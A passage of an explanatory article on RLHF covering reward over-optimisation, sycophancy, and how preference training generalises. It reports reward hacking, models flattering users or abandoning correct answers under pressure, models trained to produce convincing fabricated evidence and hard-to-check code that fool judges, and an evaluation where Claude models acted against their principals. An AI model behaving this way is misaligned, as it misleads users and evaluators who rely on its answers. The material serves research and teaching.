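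### A mostly accurate score that misleads

In the tenant's email to her landlord, draft A complains without mentioning the boiler, draft B asks for a repair, and draft C also says when someone will be at home. Suppose the tenant never told the model when she would be in, and the model made up the times in C. A contractor comparing the drafts can't know this and finds C the most helpful, so the learned rewards are still 0, 1 and 2. But if the tenant sends C, the plumber comes to an empty flat, so the true values might be 0, 1 and −1.

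The policies below maximise the KL-penalised objective for the same reference model as before, which writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%.

| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of draft C | 10% | 34% | 66% |
| Average learned reward | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| Average true value | 0.20 | 0.04 | −0.39 |

A developer who watched only the learned reward would see steady progress.

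This reward model correctly ranks only two-thirds of pairs of different drafts from the reference model, but a far more accurate one can do similar damage. If the reference model instead writes A 69% of the time, B 30% and C only 1%, C rarely appears in the comparisons, and the same scores rank 95% of pairs correctly.

| | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of draft C | 1% | 5% | 16% | 64% |
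| Average learned reward | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 1.62 |
| Average true value | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.48 | −0.29 |

Training helps at first because it mostly replaces A with B, and the reward model scores those two correctly. Once A is rare, the reward can rise further only by replacing B with C. If β goes to zero, the policy produces C every time and the true value is −1, although always producing B would give 1. Making C rarer in the data would push the reward model's accuracy above 99% without changing this outcome, so low error on the training data is not enough to guarantee a good policy.

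The turning point has a simple description. Write t for 1/β, r for the learned reward and v for the true value. As t grows, the average true value under the optimal policy π_t changes at this rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[v] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(r, v)$$

True value rises as long as higher-scoring answers tend to be better among those the policy currently writes, meaning that the learned reward r and the true value v have a positive covariance. In the second example, this covariance is 0.19 under the reference model and −0.46 at β = 0.25. The learned reward never falls, because replacing v with r turns the covariance into a variance, which can't be negative.

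The variance of the reward model's scores also affects the speed of training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly if its scores for different answers barely differ. Accuracy depends only on how the model ranks answers, not on the gaps between their scores, so a less accurate model with wider gaps can do better for a while.

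It also matters which prompts developers use to measure a reward model's accuracy. In the experiments in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench2, a public test of reward models, was a much worse guide to which reward model would train the better policy than accuracy on the training prompts. RewardBench2 accuracy was negatively correlated with improvement.

### Measuring the rise and fall

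Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using InstructGPT's prompts and training method. Tracking the true quality of answers throughout training would have taken a huge number of human labels, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models and tracked the gold reward.

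They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's parameters alone, generates n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from its starting level, closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

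The constants a and b are positive and differ between the two methods. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but β stands for the KL penalty here.) Both curves rise and then fall. The first peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. The second peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and falls more gently.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested its predictions with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, which means that policies optimised against them declined more slowly. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from the training but peaked at about the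 same distance.

Gao and colleagues also distinguish two ways the learned reward can be wrong. The first is random noise. Suppose the learned reward equals the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better on average, because selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so this kind of noise cannot make the curve turn down. The researchers attribute most of the decline to the second kind, errors on answers unlike those in the comparisons, as with draft C.

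Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's win rates replace the gold reward. This is expected, since DPO's implicit reward comes from the same kind of comparisons.

A newer study asks how far a given amount of preference data allows a policy to move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit on how much the true reward can improve:

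$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the spread of true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the reference model cannot raise this limit and risks over-optimisation. Collecting ten times as many comparisons extends the useful distance by only log 10, about 2.3.

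The proof assumes that the answers' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution, so comparing some answers gives no information about the others. Real reward models generalise to new answers, but the predicted pattern still fitted the experiments well. The highest gold reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected answers from a fixed policy rather than training one, and their judge was again a model.

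### How far a reward model's error can grow

During training, the policy moves away from the answers behind the comparisons. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, call this reward shift and give a limit on the harm it can do. Write r̂ for the learned reward, r* for the true one, D for the distribution of prompts and answers behind the comparisons and D_π for the distribution that the new policy produces:

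$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\,\Big| \;\le\; C\, \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\left(\frac{D_\pi}{D}\right)^{2}\right]}$$

The left side is how much the learned reward overstates or understates the policy's true value. The square root on the right is the reward model's typical error on its own data. C is an amplification factor that equals 1 if the policy writes the same answers as before and grows when it writes answers that were rare in the data.

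In the second example with the tenant's email, the reward model is wrong only about C, by 3 points, and C makes up 1% of the data. The model's typical error is therefore √(0.01 × 9) = 0.3.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification factor C | 1.18 | 1.98 | 6.39 |
| Limit on the gap | 0.35 | 0.59 | 1.92 |
| Actual gap | 0.14 | 0.47 | 1.91 |

The limit is loose at first and almost exact by the end, when most of the policy's answers are the overrated draft.

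Tang and colleagues assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 (the step above works on any bounded scale), that the reward model's training error is bounded, and that C is finite. The last assumption fails if the policy can write an answer that had no chance of appearing in the data, and then the theorem gives no guarantee. Developers can't calculate the limit directly, because the error on the right-hand side compares the learned reward with the true reward, which nobody observes. C can be split into one factor for a change in prompts and another for a change in answers, so new kinds of request can multiply the effect of drift already in the policy.

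Tang and colleagues also examine how programmers implement the KL penalty. Training estimates the penalty from sampled answers using log(π/π_ref). Because some of these values are extreme, programs often clip them to lie between −τ and τ, which makes the estimates less noisy but changes the objective. In the email example at β = 0.25, draft C has become 64 times more likely than under the reference, so its log-ratio is 4.15. With τ = 2, the penalty counts only 2 of that. Clipping thus weakens the penalty most for the answers whose probability has grown most, and collecting more samples does not correct this. They recommend a larger τ as the number of samples increases, because the estimates are then less noisy and need less clipping.

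### When the scores misrepresent the judges

The gold reward in these experiments is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out a second source of error, which is that human judges may not choose what they really want. They mention a robotic hand, from early work on learning from comparisons, that satisfied the people watching by only appearing to grasp a ball.

The two errors need different remedies. A simple way to tell them apart is to show the high-scoring answers to the judges. If the judges dislike the answers, the reward model predicted their choices badly, and more labels can correct it. If the judges like the answers even though they are bad, more labels from the same judges will make the problem worse.

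Length is the standard example of the first error. Suppose longer answers in the comparisons were usually better because they contained more information. A reward model can fit those choices by rewarding length itself, and the policy then learns to add words. Gao and colleagues report seeing optimised InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. In the 2024 experiments on DPO and related methods, correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

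The assumed link between choices and scores can also be wrong. People often like a step because of what it leads to. Someone helping the tenant might prefer a draft that asks for the landlord's phone number, since a call could get the boiler repaired sooner. A reward model that scores the number as valuable in itself would encourage a policy to collect phone numbers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that this problem can be severe, using an artificial example with three states. The best policy in the example gets a positive average reward, but a policy that maximises the learned reward gets −1, even though that learned reward fits the comparisons as well as any could. The example was built to demonstrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

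### When judges prefer agreement

Sycophancy, the best-studied case of the second error, means seeking a user's approval at the expense of accuracy, for example by praising weak work or agreeing with a mistake. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

All five models gave warmer feedback on the same poem or argument when the user claimed to like it. They also gave in to mild pressure. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, but when the user doubted this without giving a reason, it apologised and changed its answer to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when challenged. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. These models have long been retired, but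 the study is still useful because it also examined what the training rewarded.

The researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then used the features to predict which answer people had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The effect of agreement was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but a model optimised against these preferences can gain from agreeing on every prompt where the user states an opinion.

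A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions and compared three replies to a user who believed one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. Flattery can't explain their choices, because they didn't hold the false beliefs themselves. They couldn't look anything up, and the wrong reply was convincing.

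Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. Selecting the best of up to 32 answers with Claude 2's reward model made the assistant less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the assistant gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy existed before reinforcement learning, which Sharma and colleagues take as a sign that earlier training contributed. The evidence therefore supports the limited claim that learned preferences reward some sycophancy and that optimising against them does not reliably remove the rest.

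*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from base models to finished assistants, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. One kind, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every version with later training. When the objection named an alternative, most of these later versions abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. This is a flaw in a source of information, because an objection should count for less when the evidence for an answer is strong. The later training included supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training, so the results don't show that preference training alone is responsible.

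Results from such studies are hard to compare. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that researchers had not tested whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. An assistant may also be right to change its answer when a user says "I don't think that's right", for example if the answer was a guess.

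In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a released version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. A source cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, describes the rollback and a training reward designed specifically to discourage sycophancy. Such a reward is more direct than relying on general preferences to discourage flattery, but its designers still have to distinguish flattery from justified agreement.

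### When judges accept wrong answers

An answer can also mislead judges without agreeing with anyone. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary preference training makes wrong answers harder to detect. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice, and a coding model of the same size to write programs. Both tasks have known right answers, but the training did not use them directly.

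For the questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programs, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They noticed that people checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements. In the table, each pair of figures shows the rates before and after training. The last column covers only cases where both versions of the model were wrong.

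| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers were hardly more correct than before training. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, readers judged its answers less accurately than they would have by chance.

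The evaluators' explanations suggest how this happened. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained one made up more convincing evidence, such as plausible statistics, and its arguments no longer contradicted themselves. The trained coding model wrote tangled, hard-to-read programs, so the students relied on their own tests, and the programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt passed 58%, but it was clearer, so the students could more easily see that it was wrong. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes.

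The reward is probably the cause, rather than reinforcement learning itself. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

The time limits probably matter a lot, as three minutes is very little for a passage of that length, and the researchers did not test longer limits or more expert judges. The models were small even for 2024, and the programming reward was designed to imitate superficial checking rather than to model recorded preferences. But people who collect preferences often work quickly too, and the Arena votes were ordinary preference data. The result is good evidence that a higher approval rate can come entirely from more convincing mistakes.

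### Which remedies address which error

A stronger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to answers the reward model has seen. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, because the gold reward at any given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this could depend on their training settings. A penalty limits how much the policy can exploit errors in the learned reward but does not correct them. A developer needs some measure of true quality to choose the penalty's strength, because the learned reward keeps rising after the gold reward peaks.

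The penalty works best against overrated answers that the reference model very rarely writes. If the reference model wrote draft C once in 10,000 emails instead of once in 100, the optimal policy at β = 0.25 would write it about 2% of the time instead of 64%. But at that β, each extra point of undeserved reward multiplies an answer's odds by e⁴, or about 55, so a rare answer can still become common if its reward error is large enough. The penalty is also less effective against sycophantic answers if supervised fine-tuning has already made them common in the reference model.

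With a reward ensemble, a developer trains several reward models and trusts a score only where they agree. If three models score draft C at 2, 0 and −1, a cautious developer can use the lowest score, so C no longer earns a high reward. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or similarly pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimisation. One of these, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), reports in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". As with using several AI judges, an ensemble helps only if its members make different errors. Three models trained on the same contractors' choices would probably all overrate draft C.

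Collecting fresh labels on the current policy's answers attacks the first error more directly. Once C makes up 64% of the output, it appears in most comparisons, and judges who can see what is wrong with it will soon correct its score. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of splitting a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

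At the distance where a single round would peak, the formula gives a gold reward of b·d. Four rounds would raise that to b·d(1 + log 4), about 2.4 times as much. This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that a and b stay constant from round to round and that the distances add up. It must fail for large k, because the formula has no upper limit. It also assumes that the judges are right, but in Wen and colleagues' study, the same readers, if asked for new labels, would have approved 65% to 70% of the wrong answers they were shown.

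When judges approve wrong answers, the judgements need to improve. Sharma and colleagues found a simple way to improve those of Claude 2's reward model. Before it scored each conversation, they added a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, at the start. Selecting answers with this version gave less sycophantic results. The ordinary reward model leaves much room for improvement. For each of the hardest misconceptions, the researchers generated 4,096 answers from a model set up to be sycophantic and picked the one with the highest score. The selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with the ordinary reward model, and about 25% of the time with an ideal one that always preferred the truth.

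Detecting misleading answers from a model's internal activity looks less promising. Wen and colleagues tried a classifier that does this. A similar classifier had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but theirs did little better than chance on their own model, whose misleading answers were unintended.

Some researchers favour giving judges help, such as breaking a task into parts, generating test cases, or having other models criticise an answer or debate it. These aids could plausibly work because they target the checks that evaluators skipped. A student with ten minutes and a handful of simple tests would have caught more bad programs with a tool that proposed harder tests. The evidence is still thin. Wen and colleagues note that most research on such aids had not tried them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid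 that helps people find obvious mistakes might not help once training has removed those and left the subtler ones.

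## Whether trained behaviour carries over to new tasks and settings

Better judges improve the feedback on the prompts that developers collect, but users also send prompts unlike any of those. The training objective doesn't cover such prompts, so a model's behaviour on them depends on what carries over from its training. FLAN did well on types of task it had never trained on, so a lot can evidently carry over. Later studies have found even wider transfer, but also cases where a trivial change to the prompt undid most of what a model had learned.

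### Requests that were rare in training

InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was almost entirely English and contained very little code. But when asked in French for a story about a frog, the model wrote one in French. It also explained the purpose of a list in a short program, though not quite correctly. Ouyang and colleagues took such answers as a sign that the model had learned to follow instructions in general, not only the kinds that contractors had judged.

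GPT-3 had already learned French and code before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trained it to treat a prompt as a request, and this behaviour carried over to both. The transfer was incomplete, since InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages. Ouyang and colleagues did not measure how often it succeeded.

InstructGPT also followed instructions that developers would rather a model refused. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's outputs were much more toxic than GPT-3's. It had apparently learned to follow instructions about tone more than to be polite by default.

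InstructGPT did badly on questions with false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it answered that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain leave its altered state, though it added that no hard evidence supported this. GPT-3's answer was no more sensible, so fine-tuning had not created the problem. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training set contained too few questions with false premises for the model to generalise from. They thought that collecting examples designed to expose such mistakes could greatly reduce them, but did not test this.

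Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because French examples were scarce too. Another likely reason is that responding to a French request means doing what the user asks, which the English data rewarded. A strong habit of compliance doesn't help with a question about eating socks, where the model needs to challenge the request.

### From office work to software

Training a model on one kind of work can improve its performance on another. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks, such as deciding which of a company's software subscriptions to renew, using tools for documents, spreadsheets and web searches. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the model's first-attempt success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of work on real code repositories, rose by 5.8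 percentage points.

After training, the share of attempts on the software problems in which the model ran a formal test almost doubled, and the model reread less. Its changes to the code overlapped more with the reference solution and added far fewer lines. Ritchie and colleagues think that long tasks in any field need the same habits, such as keeping track of the overall goal and checking that each step worked. For example, a model that converts every subscription to a monthly cost makes them easier to compare, but it can overlook an annual contract that renews next week.

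The researchers call the causal part of this account a hypothesis, because their experiment did not isolate which feature of the office tasks helped. They work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the result. A program assigned the reward by checking the outcome of each task, so the study is evidence that what a model learns through reinforcement learning can transfer between fields, but not that learned preferences do.

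### Preferences from one domain, tested in another

In a well-known early study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) analysed how each stage of training changes a model. They found, using models that are now old, that RLHF generalised better than supervised fine-tuning to inputs unlike the training data but made the model's outputs less varied.

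Karouzos and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with two newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They compared six methods: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO (which labels single answers as good or bad instead of comparing pairs) and ORPO (which combines supervised fine-tuning and preferences in one loss). The models trained in one domain, the source, and the researchers tested them in another, the target. There were three such shifts:

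- from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles
- from answers on a forum for engineers to answers on a forum about cooking
- from harmful requests about cybercrime to harmful requests about violence

For the first two, GPT-5-nano compared each model's output with one written by a person. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B's summaries won these comparisons.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
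|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Supervised, on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| The same, then DPO on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| The same, then GRPO on Reddit | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |
| The same, then PPO on Reddit | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| Supervised, on Reddit and news | 61.6 | 57.3 | 4.3 |

Karouzos and colleagues emphasise the gap, which is more than eight times as large for DPO as for GRPO. They conclude that methods like DPO, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, specialise too much in the source domain. They suggest that GRPO avoids this because it learns from the model's own changing answers.

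But the column for news articles supports a different reading, because the three methods finished within two points of each other there. DPO's gap is large because it did so well on Reddit posts. PPO's is negative because the model it trained did slightly worse on them than the base model, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute partly to PPO's unstable training. A developer who cared about both kinds of summary would choose DPO. All three methods also raised the win rate on news from 36% to nearly 60% using only preferences about Reddit posts, which is substantial transfer and agrees with what Kirk and colleagues found.

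The shift from engineering to cooking made little difference to win rates, but some answers still sounded odd. When a cook asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on the engineers' forum wrote mainly about fat, smoke and the risk of fire. Karouzos and colleagues therefore tried a second judge, told to penalise technical jargon in cooking advice. Under this judge, the win rate of the DPO model trained only on engineering fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. However, the win rate of a model with supervised training on the cooking forum fell almost as much, from 64.9% to 61.5%, so the drop is weak evidence that the DPO model carried over habits specific to engineering.

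The test of harmful requests is harder to interpret as a failure of transfer. Scores were the share of answers that an OpenAI moderation program did not flag as unsafe. After GRPO with a reward model trained on cybercrime, Llama-3.1-8B scored 39.5% on requests about violence, but it scored only 43.9% on cybercrime itself, so it had hardly learned to answer safely there either. The preference data recorded which of two answers was safer, so the preferred answer could still be harmful.

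### Training on the new domain without labels

Developers often have plenty of text from a new domain but no record of which answers people prefer there. The simplest use of this text is to add it to the supervised training, as in the last row of the table. Supervised training on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries, with no preference data, brought the model to 57.3% on news, about as good as any of the three preference methods trained only on Reddit.

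Karouzos and colleagues also tried generating the missing preference data. They had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write up to three summaries of each news article, and recorded each one as preferred to the original human summary without comparing the two. Supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries raised the win rate on news to 83.4%, and adding DPO on the resulting pairs lowered it to 78.5%.

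This could simply mean the larger model writes better summaries. To check, the researchers had it summarise Reddit posts instead and trained on those summaries.

| Data for supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Win rate on news |
|---|---|
| Reddit posts, original preferences | 58.1 |
| Reddit posts, summaries from the larger model | 62.9 |
| News articles, summaries from the larger model | 78.5 |

The better writer accounts for about 5 points of the improvement and the right domain for about 16. A tenth of the synthetic summaries worked about as well as all of them. Across these experiments, the choice of data for the new domain often mattered more than the choice between DPO, GRPO and other training methods.

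But the size of the improvement depends on the judge. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano preferred the larger model's text to the human original 96.5% of the time for news, so a model that learned to imitate that text was likely to win with this judge. Karouzos and colleagues compared GPT-5-nano's choices with people's only for the two forums, on 60 pairs from each, and not for news summaries, where its choices showed the largest gains. Agreement on the forums was similar to agreement between people, which was itself modest. Cohen's kappa between the judge and individual annotators ranged from 0.22 to 0.55, where 0 is agreement at the level of chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

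For harmful requests, synthetic data worked in both domains. The larger model wrote safe responses to requests about violence, and GRPO with a reward model trained on them brought Llama-3.1-8B to 95.6% on violence and 99.8% on cybercrime, which the data did not cover. Safe answering can therefore carry over between kinds of harm once a model has properly learned it, but later training can also weaken it. OLMo-3-7B reached 95.6% on violence after supervised fine-tuning on the synthetic data, then fell to 63.1% after DPO on the same data. KTO and ORPO did not cause this drop. Karouzos and colleagues could only suggest that DPO's way of contrasting answers sometimes overwrites earlier training.

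### Less varied answers

Preference training tends to make a model's answers more alike, and the KL-penalised objective shows why. When the tenant's three drafts have reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, two emails written independently are the same draft 46% of the time. At β = 1 the optimal policy spreads its probability more evenly, and the chance of a match falls to 34%. As β shrinks further, the draft with the highest reward gets more of the probability, and the chance of a match rises to 51% at β = 0.5 and 90% at β = 0.25.

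Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss by having a model summarise each of 500 articles 16 times. They turned each summary into a vector e that represents its meaning, and for K summaries of one article they calculated:

$$\text{diversity} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so 16 summaries with the same meaning would have a diversity of 0. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on news.

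| Training data | Supervised only | With DPO | With PPO | With GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Reddit and news, then Reddit preferences | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Synthetic news | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

In the first row, all three preference methods reduce diversity, as expected. But the lowest figures in the table are for synthetic news, where supervised fine-tuning alone caused the loss. Training a model to copy one writer evidently narrows its output at least as much as optimising a reward does. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

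The synthetic data also made summaries of unrelated articles more alike. Summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses". Such stock phrases appeared in about 10% of these summaries, close to the larger model's rate, compared with about 0.2% of summaries written by people.

How much this loss of diversity matters depends on the use. It matters little to a reader who wants one accurate summary and would never see the other 15, and Karouzos and colleagues also found that the summaries contradicted each other less. It matters much more to someone who asks for 16 story ideas, or to a developer who generates several answers to pick the best, because if the answers are nearly identical they probably share their mistakes. The win rate could rise as diversity fell because a judge that sees one answer at a time can't detect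 how similar the answers are.

### From conversation to work with tools

Changing the subject of a prompt is a fairly mild shift. Assistants now also act as agents, using tools for tasks such as searching files or sending emails. A model that gives appropriate answers in conversation may not act accordingly when managing an inbox.

*Teaching Claude why* describes how Anthropic's models behaved in the company's agentic misalignment evaluation, which gives a model with access to tools an opportunity to act against the people it works for. The models sometimes did so, and Anthropic's researchers considered two main explanations. Later training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have come from the original training on text and later training had failed to suppress it.

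They now believe that the second is largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was RLHF on ordinary conversations without tools. According to Anthropic, this had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. When Claude 4 was given tools, it may have fallen back on patterns from its original training. This is a company's diagnosis of its own models. It also concerns tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, so it does not show how often Claude misbehaved in ordinary work.

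A trained model can behave differently in two settings that call for exactly the same decisions. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, studied the harness, the prompts, tools and control software that connect a model to its task. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to complete small tasks on web pages. The harness described each situation as a list of labelled fields, such as the instruction, the state of the page and the available actions. After training, the model completed 85.0% of tasks. When the researchers reversed the order of the fields without changing their contents, it completed 19.2%.

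Other changes did less damage. Showing the available actions in a different layout barely changed the success rate (86.0%), while reassigning the codes that stood for the actions lowered it to between 57% and 68%. Renaming the speakers in a chat template had not changed Hewitt and colleagues' conclusions, but they had also used the new names in training. Mu and colleagues changed the prompt only after training.

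They describe the effect with a simple identity:

$$J = C - M$$

J is the return the model achieves, which is its reward minus a KL penalty. C is the best return any model could achieve with that harness, and M is the return this model loses through its own decisions. With the original order of fields, J was 0.423 and M was 0.015. With the order reversed, J was −0.046 and M was 0.484. C is 0.438 in both cases, so the task had not become harder, and the whole drop in J came from the model's response to an unfamiliar layout.

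This also means that a poor result after a change of harness may be temporary. In another experiment, the new harness let the model make two clicks in one step. Success fell at first, but after further training the model did better than one given the same amount of extra training on the old harness. The experiments used small models and simple web tasks, with task success as the reward. Larger models with more varied training may well be less sensitive to layout.

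### Identical questions under two labels

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model that fails to generalise when only a label changes. They took multiple-choice questions from a school science test and put either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each one. Then they wrote example answers for two policies, named Alice and Bob. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. Each answer begins with the policy's name.

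The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 examples, half for each policy. The fine-tuned model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, whatever the label. They then applied reinforcement learning using only questions with label A, and rewarded correct answers. Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and accuracy under label B fell from 0.40 to 0.

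The model had not forgotten any science, since the questions were the same under both labels. To explain the result, Barzdukas and colleagues describe the model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

Suppose training can change only the numbers η, which set the weights. If policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ on the training prompts and the whole mixture earns r̄, then following the gradient changes each η at this rate:

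$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

Policies that do better than the mixture gain weight, and the others lose it. If each policy is right 60% of the time when it answers, then under label A Alice's average reward is 0.6 and Bob's is 0, so Alice's weight w grows until it reaches 1. Accuracy is 0.6w under label A and 0.6(1 − w) under label B, so raising it under one label lowers it by the same amount under the other. In preliminary runs with ordinary random sampling, accuracy under label A did double, from 0.30 to 0.60. The main figures come from always taking the most probable token, which exaggerates small imbalances in the starting mixture.

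The pattern held for three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also held in a version without names, where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese, and when a reading test and a science test replaced the two labels.

This model failed because its builders designed it to, and Barzdukas and colleagues say they do not expect natural failures to look much like it. But it shows that better results in training can directly cause worse results elsewhere, with no loss of ability. No one knows how often ordinary training produces mixtures of this kind.

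### What a proof of generalisation requires

There are also theoretical reasons to expect good generalisation under some conditions. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved that a policy trained on n prompts comes close to the best possible policy on new ones. They describe each prompt x and answer a by a list of features φ(x, a) and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

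$$r(x, a) = \langle \theta^*, \varphi(x, a) \rangle$$

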